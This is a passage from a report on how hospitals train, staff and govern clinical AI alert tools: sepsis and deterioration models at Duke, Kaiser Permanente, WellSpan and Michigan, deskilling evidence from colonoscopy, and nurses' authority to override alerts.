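An update can make a tool safer in one way and more dangerous in another, and staff may notice only the improvement. The early-warning model described at the beginning monitored 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate, and raised 40 true alerts and 190 false ones. Suppose an update raises the alert threshold, so that the model now raises 30 true alerts and 95 false ones. The share of correct alerts rises from 17% to 24%, and nurses are pleased to be interrupted less. But the number of patients who deteriorate without an alert doubles from 10 to 20. Nurses who had learned that the absence of an alert was fairly reassuring need to be told that it is now less reassuring.

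Retraining should depend on what changed. Staff need a notice about a new screen colour, but a short training session if the threshold, inputs, intended patients or required response changes. The session should include a few planted errors from the new version and be given to every shift before that version goes live. According to TechTarget, Mayo Clinic sends clinicians a newsletter on the same day each month and develops further training when IT requests show that people are struggling. This works for difficulties users notice, but they don't file requests about errors they have missed.

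Staff also forget what they learned, even when nothing has changed. Marsack and colleagues, who followed their ward nurses for 90 days, recommend planned reinforcement after a sepsis course. The right interval for refresher training on an AI tool is unknown, but a unit could set it by retesting staff on the held-back cases until scores begin to fall.

### Loss of unaided skill

Training people to use a tool well may leave them less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. Once introduced, the software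 was on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They had practised for almost 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter most, did not change.

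The study was not randomised, and critics have suggested other causes. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are counted, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. If so, the change should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

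A Norwegian trial gives some support to that more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed, which is not a significant change. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it, but after adjustment they were no better without it than they had been at the start.

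Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so any loss may fade after doctors stop using the tool. The trial was also too small to rule out a lasting loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish arrangement is closer to what would happen in an ICU, where staff would usually lose the tool for a night during a computer failure, or move for a shift to a unit that doesn't have it.

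It is unknown how far the colonoscopy evidence applies to intensive care. Colonoscopy is a visual search that a doctor repeats many times a week, and its results are easy to count. Recognising a deteriorating patient draws on examination, conversation and dozens of measurements, and a nurse keeps practising much of this even when a risk score is on the screen. But a nurse who lets the score decide which patient to see first may stop practising that choice.

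Several intensive care doctors replied to the Polish study in a letter (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). They prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and building AI literacy, including duties under the EU's AI Act, into training. Neither colonoscopy study tested these proposals. In a reply to this letter and others, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

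The reply also contains a warning for hospitals that evaluate a tool by alternating days with and without it. If using the tool makes staff perform worse on the days without it, that decline exaggerates the tool's measured benefit. The hospital would also need to measure unaided performance before anyone had used the tool.

An ICU can collect that figure only once, and would get it from the predictions staff record during a silent run. The unit could repeat the exercise every six months, hiding the score until staff have answered. It is better to switch the tool off completely only in simulation, since a real patient might need the warning.

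## Sepsis Watch at Duke: nurses who review the model's output

A hospital can have a few nurses review a model's alerts instead of teaching every doctor to read them. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina did so in November 2018 with Sepsis Watch, which uses a deep learning model (a many-layered neural network) to estimate which patients will develop sepsis. The reviewers were rapid response nurses, and Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, an account by one of the project's leaders, says the team worked with nurses from the cardiac ICU. The patients were in the emergency department, and in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020), Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues say they did not train the model to detect sepsis in intensive care. We can therefore learn more from Duke about how ICU nurses can review alerts than about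 how such a tool would work for ICU patients.

Duke chose this arrangement because an earlier automatic alert had failed. That alert used the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. According to slides in Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Creating an Ecosystem for Integrating Machine Learning into Clinical Care* (2019), the alert interrupted staff 447 times a day, for an average of 42 patients. Only 6.8% of the patients who triggered it had a diagnosis of sepsis at discharge, and staff cancelled most of the alerts. The project team decided that staff who were already tired of alerts might not be the right people to receive more.

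### From a red card to treatment

Suppose a man comes to the emergency department with a cough and a fever. Every five minutes, the software checks new data from his record against a fixed definition of sepsis. He meets it if he has at least two signs of inflammation (such as a fast pulse and a high temperature), an order for blood cultures, and at least one sign of organ failure (such as low blood pressure). Once an hour, the model also uses his vital signs, blood results, drugs, age and earlier illnesses to estimate his risk of meeting that definition within the next four hours.

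The result appears on a nurse's tablet as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the definition of sepsis, while red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk. The nurse is elsewhere in the hospital and has other duties. When the man's card turns red, the nurse reads his record and phones the attending physician. A nurse quoted in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) described opening such a call with the patient's name, bed and complaint, mentioning the tests already done, and asking whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis.

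The doctor can treat the man for sepsis, keep watching him or rule sepsis out. If the doctor decides to treat, the nurse moves him to a list that tracks the treatment bundle, a set of steps that the US Medicare programme uses to measure hospitals. Antibiotics, a blood lactate test and blood cultures are due within three hours, and further steps within six. Emergency staff order and give all the treatment. The nurse watches for overdue items, phones about them, and leaves a note for the doctor who takes over when the man is admitted.

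On an average day, about 14 patients met the definition and about seven were at high risk, so a fixed rule that needed no learned model flagged roughly two thirds of them. This helps explain a complaint from one doctor, who was willing to bet that a call would follow every order for blood cultures. The order was part of the definition, so the call was partly based on the doctor's own suspicion.

Before launch, the team ran the system silently for three months. To limit the nurse's workload, the team aimed for a threshold that would produce no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay. They had instructions to contact the treating team if they saw a patient who needed immediate help, and any silent run in an ICU would need the same precaution.

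In *Leveraging Deep Learning and Rapid Response Team Nurses to Improve Sepsis Management* (2018), Sendak, Bedoya and colleagues planned for the nurses to examine flagged patients as well as read their records. In practice, the nurses reviewed patients remotely, so they could not see how ill a patient looked. They could still add something to the score because they read the emergency staff's notes, which one nurse described as the biggest thing to look for.

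### Training and the project committee

The nurses had more training than the doctors. They met in person to review how to diagnose and treat sepsis, and then to work through each step in a test version of the application filled with artificial data. They also discussed who was responsible for what, and could later consult a 75-slide guide, a one-page handout and a training website. Emergency doctors learned about the programme through faculty meetings and emails. Some were still confused when the nurses began calling, and nurses remembered doctors asking who they were and whether the call was about a lawsuit.

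The training prepared both groups well to use the application, but not to doubt its output. They saw figures on the model's overall performance and examples of patients in whom it could have detected sepsis hours before the clinical diagnosis, which show the model at its best. Neither Sendak and colleagues nor Sandhu and colleagues describe any practice with wrong outputs. The guide's stated messages included that the pilot could help save lives and that the tool was easy to use.

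The project had its own governance committee, separate from Duke's hospital-wide algorithm committee. Nurses held eight of its 14 seats, ranging from the chief nursing officer to one working nurse each from the emergency department and the rapid response team. An emergency doctor and the director of the institute that built the tool also had seats. The committee first met on 10 December 2018, five weeks after the launch, so it could not have decided whether to launch. Hospital leaders had settled the launch plan in October.

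During the six-month pilot, front-line staff used the committee to change how the system worked. At first, when treatment was overdue, the rapid response nurse called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. The committee approved direct calls to the patient's bedside nurse instead. Nurses had also been keeping paper notes beside the tablet, so an update in early 2019 added room for longer comments and showed which treatments doctors had ordered but patients had not yet received. The rapid response nurses and the committee reviewed that update before it went live.

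The committee was less well equipped to judge whether the tool was safe. The first of its four stated goals was to promote use of the application. Its weekly reports counted patients on the lists, how long they waited there, and how promptly those on the treatment list received each part of the bundle. Those treatment figures would leave out patients whom the model missed and patients whose doctors wrongly ruled out sepsis. The developers separately monitored the model's inputs and outputs for unexpected changes, but that would not reveal missed patients either. To find them, the committee would have had to start from all patients later diagnosed with sepsis and work backwards.

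### The work behind the phone calls

Between January and April 2019, Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses generally trusted the tool and liked the work. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the unit because it allowed a different kind of thinking. The doctors were less convinced. One had sent at least two patients to the ICU without getting a call about them, and said many false alarms were for problems such as worsening lung disease. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the programme, and several of the researchers were named inventors of the model, so the interviews may make the tool look better than it was.

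Doctors paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up, but every call still interrupted them. Nurses learned to avoid calling at the end of a shift, to group several patients into one call, and to ask whether it was a good time. They mentioned details from the record to show they had read it. Some also waited for more test results because they felt uneasy calling about a patient with so little information. The extra results could make the call more useful, but waiting for them took time. Before the launch, half the emergency patients who developed sepsis met the definition within 1.9 hours of arriving, and one nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a busy doctor. A delay that long could use up most of the model's warning time.

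The calls also disturbed the usual hierarchy between doctors and nurses. A nurse who had never worked with the doctor and had not seen the patient was raising a diagnosis the doctor might have missed. The developers had given explanations low priority because sepsis has many causes but largely the same treatment, so when a doctor asked why the score was high, the nurse often had no answer. In *AI Can Help Patients*, Dina Sarro, a Duke nurse practitioner, recalls being in that position and describes doctors who were indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them.

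Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a sociologist, studied Sepsis Watch for two years (PS News, 2023) and called the nurses' response "repair work". They published *Repairing Innovation* through the research institute Data & Society. According to the institute's summary of their argument, a new AI system breaks existing social arrangements, and somebody has to repair them before the technology can work as intended. At Duke, the nurses did most of this repair. They worked around the professional hierarchy and managed doctors' irritation as well as their own feelings. This work took a toll on their well-being, according to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*.

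Elish and Watkins argue that people overlook this labour because they associate innovation with inventing a system, which is typically elite and male work, rather than with making it function day to day. The committee's weekly figures, for example, did not count calls or the time nurses spent preparing them. If a nurse waited to call until the doctor was likely to listen, the figures would show only that the patient stayed longer on the first list, which looks like a delay. A hospital that budgeted from such figures could easily give nurses too little time for the work that made doctors listen.

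### Faster treatment and survival

Duke's results show that patients received the bundle much more promptly, but give little reliable information about survival. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary figures that the project's manager presented in 2019. HIMSS's *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis* (2023), a case study from a health technology organisation, gives later figures.

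| Source | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Data Management | Bundle compliance, Duke University Hospital | 28% | 63% |
| HIMSS | Bundle compliance, Duke University Hospital | 31% | 68% |
| HIMSS | Bundle compliance, Duke Regional Hospital | 49% | 73% |
| HIMSS | Observed deaths from sepsis, three hospitals | 8% | 5.5% |

The 2019 figures compare the hospital with its own earlier performance, without a control group. The "after" period also seems to begin in October 2018, a month before the launch. The rise in compliance from 28% to 63% is too large to dismiss easily, but it doesn't show what the model contributed. A nurse could also raise compliance by chasing overdue antibiotics for patients identified by the fixed definition alone. To separate the model's effect from the nurses', Duke would have needed a comparison group in which nurses made the same calls without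 the model's predictions.

Better compliance also does not necessarily save lives. When Medicare introduced the bundle measure nationally, the death rate among patients with suspected sepsis stayed at about 20%. Sendak and colleagues noted that very early antibiotics may not improve outcomes and planned to check whether Sepsis Watch led to overtreatment.

The fall in deaths reported by HIMSS is hard to interpret. HIMSS gives no study design, and it uses the case study to promote its own scheme for rating hospitals' record systems. Its figure is for observed deaths, and it does not mention adjusting for how ill the patients were. Better detection can lower such a rate by adding milder cases. If 80 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, the rate is 8%. If the hospital also identifies 455 patients with mild sepsis who would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 5.5%, although the same 80 people die.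 Only a large increase in detection could explain the whole fall this way, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

Duke had registered a study with bundle compliance as the main outcome. Other outcomes included deaths, ICU use and length of stay. Duke chose a before-and-after design partly because trained nurses could not easily set aside what they had learned when treating a comparison group. The study ended in July 2019 with 32,003 participants, according to the registry data in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. No peer-reviewed report of its clinical results appears to have followed. Even a careful report might not have established whether the death rate changed. In the six months of 2018 that Duke used as a baseline, 122 of 1,377 emergency patients with sepsis died in hospital, or 8.9%. With as many patients afterwards, the margin of error on any change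 in that rate would be about two percentage points either way.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a before-and-after study of a different model in two emergency departments, did report survival. It associates that model with a 1.9-percentage-point fall in the sepsis death rate, the first such finding for deep learning that its authors know of. Some later accounts of Duke's work claim more than the data support. For example, the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* presents figures from before the launch as evidence of improvement.

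The main evaluation since 2020, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), tested the model's accuracy on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, which is very good. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alerts that are correct across all possible thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so false alarms could still be common. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere Med, the company that licensed the model.

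Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019. The HIMSS case study, the latest dated account of the tool in use at Duke, describes it as running at all three hospitals and assessing patients every 15 minutes. It is unclear whether nurses still make the calls as they did during the pilot.

### What kept the decision with the doctor

The most important protection was that emergency staff, not the tool, gave every order. No patient went on the treatment list until the attending physician had reviewed the case and agreed. The team also avoided the name "code sepsis" because it might have suggested that specialists were taking over, as they do for a stroke. A doctor who disagreed could say so on the phone, whereas the thyroid specialist in Toro-Tobon's example had to write a justification. Most usefully, the doctor could examine the patient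 and get information that neither the model nor the nurse had.

Doctors still felt some pressure. Some feared a malpractice suit if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. Others ordered tests sooner or watched a patient more closely even when they distrusted the score. As in the Imperial simulation, advice that doctors rejected could still affect what they did next. At Duke, this may often have helped, since a second look takes little effort and sepsis can develop quickly.

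The arrangement was weaker when the doctor was wrong. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that if a doctor was not worried about sepsis, the nurse did not argue, because the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen. Another thought that doctors who didn't know the nurse would react badly to being urged to give antibiotics. A doctor could therefore mistakenly dismiss a correct warning on the phone without being challenged. Duke later stopped requiring a call when the doctor had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This spared doctors some interruptions but also removed a chance to reconsider a patient whose score had risen since the doctor's decision.

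The second nurse thought it would be different if the nurses worked in the emergency department with the doctors. In an ICU, the nurses usually would work alongside the doctors, so they might find it easier to question a doctor's answer. But they could also be interrupted by any alarm or any colleague who needed help, so they would need protected time to review the alerts.

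## Remote alert review and the right to override

Duke's nurses reviewed alerts from emergency departments. In other hospital systems, central teams of nurses monitor many wards remotely and contact ward staff only when an alert seems to matter. Elsewhere, alerts go directly to the bedside nurse, who follows a protocol. Most of the evidence on both arrangements comes from general wards and emergency departments, where staff watch each patient less closely than in an ICU and so have more to gain from a warning.

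### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

Kaiser Permanente Northern California owns 21 hospitals. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the chance that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to the ICU within the next 12 hours. The model is a logistic regression, much simpler than Duke's neural network, and it raises an alert when the estimated risk reaches 8%.

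In Kaiser's two-hospital pilot, which began in 2013, ward clinicians could see the scores on their own screens. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* describes how Kaiser removed the scores from those screens before extending the programme and sent the alerts to a remote nurse instead. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and, if it supports the alert, calls the hospital's rapid response nurse. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who may start treatment, move the patient to the ICU or arrange palliative care. At Duke, by contrast, the nurse who phoned the doctor had not seen the patient.

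The rapid response nurse has three hours to act and record an assessment, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Kaiser dedicates 4.2 full-time posts to this job at each hospital. At 40 hours a week per post, that is exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, with nobody to cover leave.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the programme as it spread to the other 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The study compared patients who crossed the alert threshold where the programme was running with patients who crossed it where the programme had not yet started. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness and other differences, the risk of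 death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Patients who didn't cross the threshold did no worse with the programme, so the extra attention to flagged patients doesn't seem to have harmed them.

The study was large but not randomised, and practical considerations determined when most hospitals joined. The researchers found no consistent changes in monitoring or treatment that might explain the lower death rate, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. The programme also provided rapid response nurses who had no regular patients, and these nurses might have saved lives even with a cruder score.

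Kaiser Permanente says the study found that the system prevented an average of 520 deaths a year over three and a half years, or about 1,820 in total. That figure seems to be a projection to all the hospitals' patients. It is too high to be a count of deaths prevented during the study, because the group with working alerts had only 15,487 hospital stays, and the estimated difference of 3.8 percentage points comes to about 590 deaths.

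Later figures from Kaiser mostly describe how the programme runs. AHRQ reports that rapid response nurses complied with the required steps more than 90% of the time, but this measures whether they recorded an assessment within three hours, not whether the assessment was right. Other hospitals have produced better evidence that acting on such alerts can help. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a difference in outcome probably comes from the response to the alert. The study found significantly fewer escalations in care with the intervention.

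None of this transfers directly to intensive care. Kaiser's model does not score ICU patients, and a three-hour limit that suits a 12-hour warning would be far too long for a patient whose blood pressure is falling now.

### WellSpan's Central Alerts Team

WellSpan Health, an American hospital system, first used on-site nurses to respond to sepsis. Bundle compliance rose and deaths fell, but the gains faded when the nurses took on other duties, according to AHRQ's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023). WellSpan then moved the work to a remote Central Alerts Team, which its case study for HIMSS (2021) compares to air traffic control. Because these nurses work remotely, ward staff cannot pull them away for tasks such as lifting a patient.

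The team's nurses have worked in emergency or critical care. When an alert arrives, a nurse reads the record, contacts the patient's doctor or nurse with a recommendation, and checks that tests and antibiotics follow on time. In response to false alarms, WellSpan also switched off alerts for the period just after surgery, when normal vital signs can look like sepsis.

In the last year of a 28-month study at four WellSpan hospitals, the median monthly death rate among sepsis patients was 5.29%, compared with an expected 7.75%. Bundle compliance rose from about 50% to about 90%. The number of patients diagnosed with sepsis did not change, so WellSpan probably did not lower its death rate just by counting more mild cases, as Duke may have done. But the study had no comparison group. And because the alerts fire when vital signs and blood results reach preset limits, WellSpan's experience is more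 evidence about remote nurses than about learned models.

A remote ICU monitoring centre reached the same arrangement by trial and error. In *Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance*, from the critical care nurses' association AACN, its staff recall that bedside nurses originally had to complete a sepsis screen after every alert. Requiring a response to every alert does not ensure that anyone thinks about it. The nurses were busy with other tasks and often dismissed the alerts, so the centre's leaders gave the screening to a dedicated nurse.

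Alerts sent straight to the bedside can still work. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes how COMPOSER, a model linked to fewer sepsis deaths in two emergency departments, notifies the emergency nurse directly. CONCERN, another warning score, estimates risk from how nurses document their checks on a patient. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* reports a randomised study of nearly 60,000 patients in which the risk of death fell by 35.6%. That is a very large effect for a warning score, and other hospitals should try to reproduce it. No study has compared remote and bedside review of the same model's alerts.

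### How many alerts one reviewer can check

Suppose one remote nurse receives 120 alerts in a 12-hour shift. That leaves six minutes for each, without a break. If reading a record takes four minutes and one alert in four leads to a ten-minute conversation with the ward, the work takes 780 minutes, but the shift has only 720. If half the alerts arrive within three hours, the nurse has three minutes for each of those. The nurse can keep up only by reading less of each record or calling about fewer patients, and the hospital won't notice unless someone checks the alerts the nurse closed.

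Kaiser Permanente's load is much lighter. It reports more than 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or about 22 per 12-hour shift for the whole central team. The load is lighter partly because Kaiser accepts missed cases. At its threshold, the model raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%, so about half of the deteriorations come without an alert. A hospital could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but it would need more reviewers.

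The number of patients monitored is therefore a poor guide to staffing. Remote nurses at UCHealth in Colorado monitor up to 500 patients at once, according to *UC Health uses remote nurses to monitor AI-driven sepsis alerts*, a notice from AONL, a nurse leaders' organisation. At Kaiser's alert rate, 500 patients would produce 14 alerts a day, but a more sensitive sepsis tool could produce several times as many.

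Silencing repeated alerts for the same patient helps up to a point. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, alerts were most frequent just after admission, and silencing them for eight hours after each one would have substantially reduced their number. But the positive predictive value stayed low, and if a patient got worse during those eight hours, staff would receive no new alert.

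### The dispute at UC Davis

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report about a nurse who disagreed with a sepsis alert. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that her patient had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because it had not accounted for his leukaemia, a blood cancer that can disturb the white-cell count doctors use as a sign of infection. By her account, hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and she could have been disciplined if she had overridden the alert and been wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried some risk of infection and could add to his costs, and the test was negative.

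UC Davis replied that steps such as the blood test are recommended, not required. A nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the physician, and the hospital does not discipline anyone for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care.

In both accounts the nurse calls a doctor, but they differ on whether she could hold off while she did so and whether she risked punishment. If the hospital is right about its own rules, an experienced nurse still believed that she had to comply, so the freedom to override didn't help her. However, the negative result doesn't prove that she should have skipped the test. Leukaemia also weakens the body's defences, which makes a missed infection especially dangerous.

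A case from Nevada is a clearer example of a protocol causing danger. Adam Hart, a nurse helping in an emergency department, received an order to give intravenous fluid to an elderly woman after a sepsis alert. He saw a dialysis catheter, realised that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid, and refused, even when the charge nurse told him to go ahead. A doctor who overheard the argument changed the treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* says the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead of fluid, but Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* says the patient received fluid slowly. The hospital declined to discuss the case. The woman may have had sepsis, as the alert indicated, but Hart objected to the treatment that followed from it.

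### The arguments over standard protocols

Nurses' unions argue that such rules make nurses responsible for software they can't question. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, complains that false alarms take up nursing time. In its survey of 1,042 nurses, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override the software, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this subject and the questions covered staffing as well as treatment, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

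Remote alert review can still draw complaints from bedside staff about false alerts. Elven Mitchell, an ICU nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's Modesto hospital, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. That took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

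Mitchell's estimate is compatible with the lower death rate that Escobar and colleagues found. In their comparison group, 20.9% of patients who crossed the threshold entered the ICU at some point during their stay and 14.4% died in hospital, so about two thirds or more did neither. A programme can save lives even if most of its alerts concern patients who would have recovered anyway. However, the nurses who answer the alerts can't see which deaths were avoided, so the wasted visits are more visible to them.

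Hospitals have good reasons for a standard response. Sepsis is easy to miss in a patient who still looks well, and a delay while a nurse and a doctor debate an alert can harm the patient. The American Medical Association reports that in the non-randomised study of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the others. The software can also influence bedside judgement. A Michigan nurse who trains others told the *Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

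How much freedom a nurse should have to override an alert depends on the step the protocol calls for. Suppose 100 alerts include 20 true cases of sepsis, and nurses who may decide alone correctly dismiss 60 of the 80 false alerts but also dismiss three of the true ones. If the first step is a blood test, they have spared 60 patients a needle but delayed treatment for three people with sepsis, which is a bad trade. If the step is two litres of fluid and some of the 60 have failing kidneys, the trade may be a good one. A protocol can reasonably require someone to examine every flagged patient while letting staff withhold a treatment that looks dangerous.

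### What makes an override usable

No trial has compared rules for overriding an AI tool, so the best guide is what went wrong in these cases. Staff need to know before the alert arrives what they may decide alone. In an ICU, a sepsis protocol might divide authority like this:

| Role | May decide alone | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Remote reviewer | To close an alert caused by an obvious data error | Any other alert, to the bedside nurse |
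| Bedside nurse | To hold a treatment that looks unsafe | The reason, to the doctor at once |
| Resident | To change or decline the treatment | A continuing disagreement, to the consultant |
| Consultant | The final plan for the patient | Repeated errors, to the oversight committee |

The nurse's authority to hold a treatment does little good if the doctor takes an hour to answer, because sepsis can get worse in that time. Hart's patient was lucky that a doctor was within earshot. The protocol should set a time limit for the doctor's reply and name the person to call next.

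Recording an override should take no longer than accepting the alert. A list of five reasons would cover most cases: wrong data, a patient the tool was not meant for, another explanation for the signs, treatment already under way, and treatment unsafe for this patient. Beebe would have picked "another explanation" and Hart "treatment unsafe". Repeated overrides for another explanation suggest a fault in the model, while repeated overrides for unsafe treatment suggest a fault in the protocol. If nurses on one unit kept entering leukaemia as the other explanation, the hospital could adjust the alert for those patients, much as WellSpan did for patients after surgery.

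Hospitals have to write protection from reprisal into the protocol, whether or not the law gives nurses a right to override. They should judge an override by what the nurse knew at the time, since even good judgement will sometimes be wrong. They should apply the same standard to a nurse who follows a bad alert, because staff who are questioned only about overrides will learn that it is safer for them to agree with the alert.

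Nurses need a way to challenge the tool itself as well as its individual outputs. In 2023, UC Davis introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beforehand, Beebe, who is also a union representative, used the union's contract to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders. She told Scientific American that the leaders had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond to BioButton's alerts. After about a year, the hospital dropped the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

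### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Staff may override few outputs because the model is usually right or because they have stopped checking. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 treatment recommendations and override 5% of them:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that were justified | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 | 160 |

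A committee that reviewed only overrides would prefer Unit B, where 80% were justified, to Unit A, where 70% were. It would miss the 160 wrong recommendations that Unit B accepted. A random sample of 100 acceptances from each unit would probably reveal the problem, with about 17 errors from Unit B and one or none from Unit A. Reviewers should judge each case without knowing what the clinician did, so that the clinician's decision doesn't influence their view of the recommendation.

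The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* compared how the same clinicians responded to the same alerts at different times. The clinicians were about 28% less likely to act during follow-up visits and slightly less likely to act later in the working day. To judge whether an update has made staff more or less careful, an ICU should therefore compare night shifts before the update with night shifts after it.

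Where remote nurses screen the alerts, the audit has to include alerts they closed without calling the ward. Closing an alert this way is also an override, and ward staff never hear about it. Checking a monthly sample of closed alerts against what happened to the patients over the next day would show whether the nurses were dismissing true warnings and whether they did so more often on the busiest shifts.

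## Two hospital committees: Michigan and Duke

An audit does little good unless someone can act on its findings. In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that a sepsis model was raising too many alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off. Michigan has published the charter of its clinical AI committee, and Duke has published descriptions of a similar committee, so we can compare their powers. Both committees oversee tools across a whole health system, including intensive care.

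### The pause in April 2020

Michigan used the Epic Sepsis Model, which the record-system vendor Epic released in 2018. The model gives each adult inpatient a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it on data from three other health care organisations and recommended an alert threshold between five and eight, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A hospital operations committee at Michigan chose six.

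*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, uses a stronger word, saying that the hospital's clinical AI committee chose to "decommission" the model. The committee's chair co-wrote the letter.

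The letter uses the case to explain dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the patients it is now used on. In the older records, fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. The software had not changed by the spring of 2020, but many patients then had fevers caused by a new virus, so fever was a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

Wong, Cao and colleagues measured how alerts changed at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. They compared two one-week periods, one three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and the other three weeks after it, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

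| Daily average, all 24 hospitals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

Part of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. That part is unrelated to the model's accuracy. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day and the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from extra alerts.

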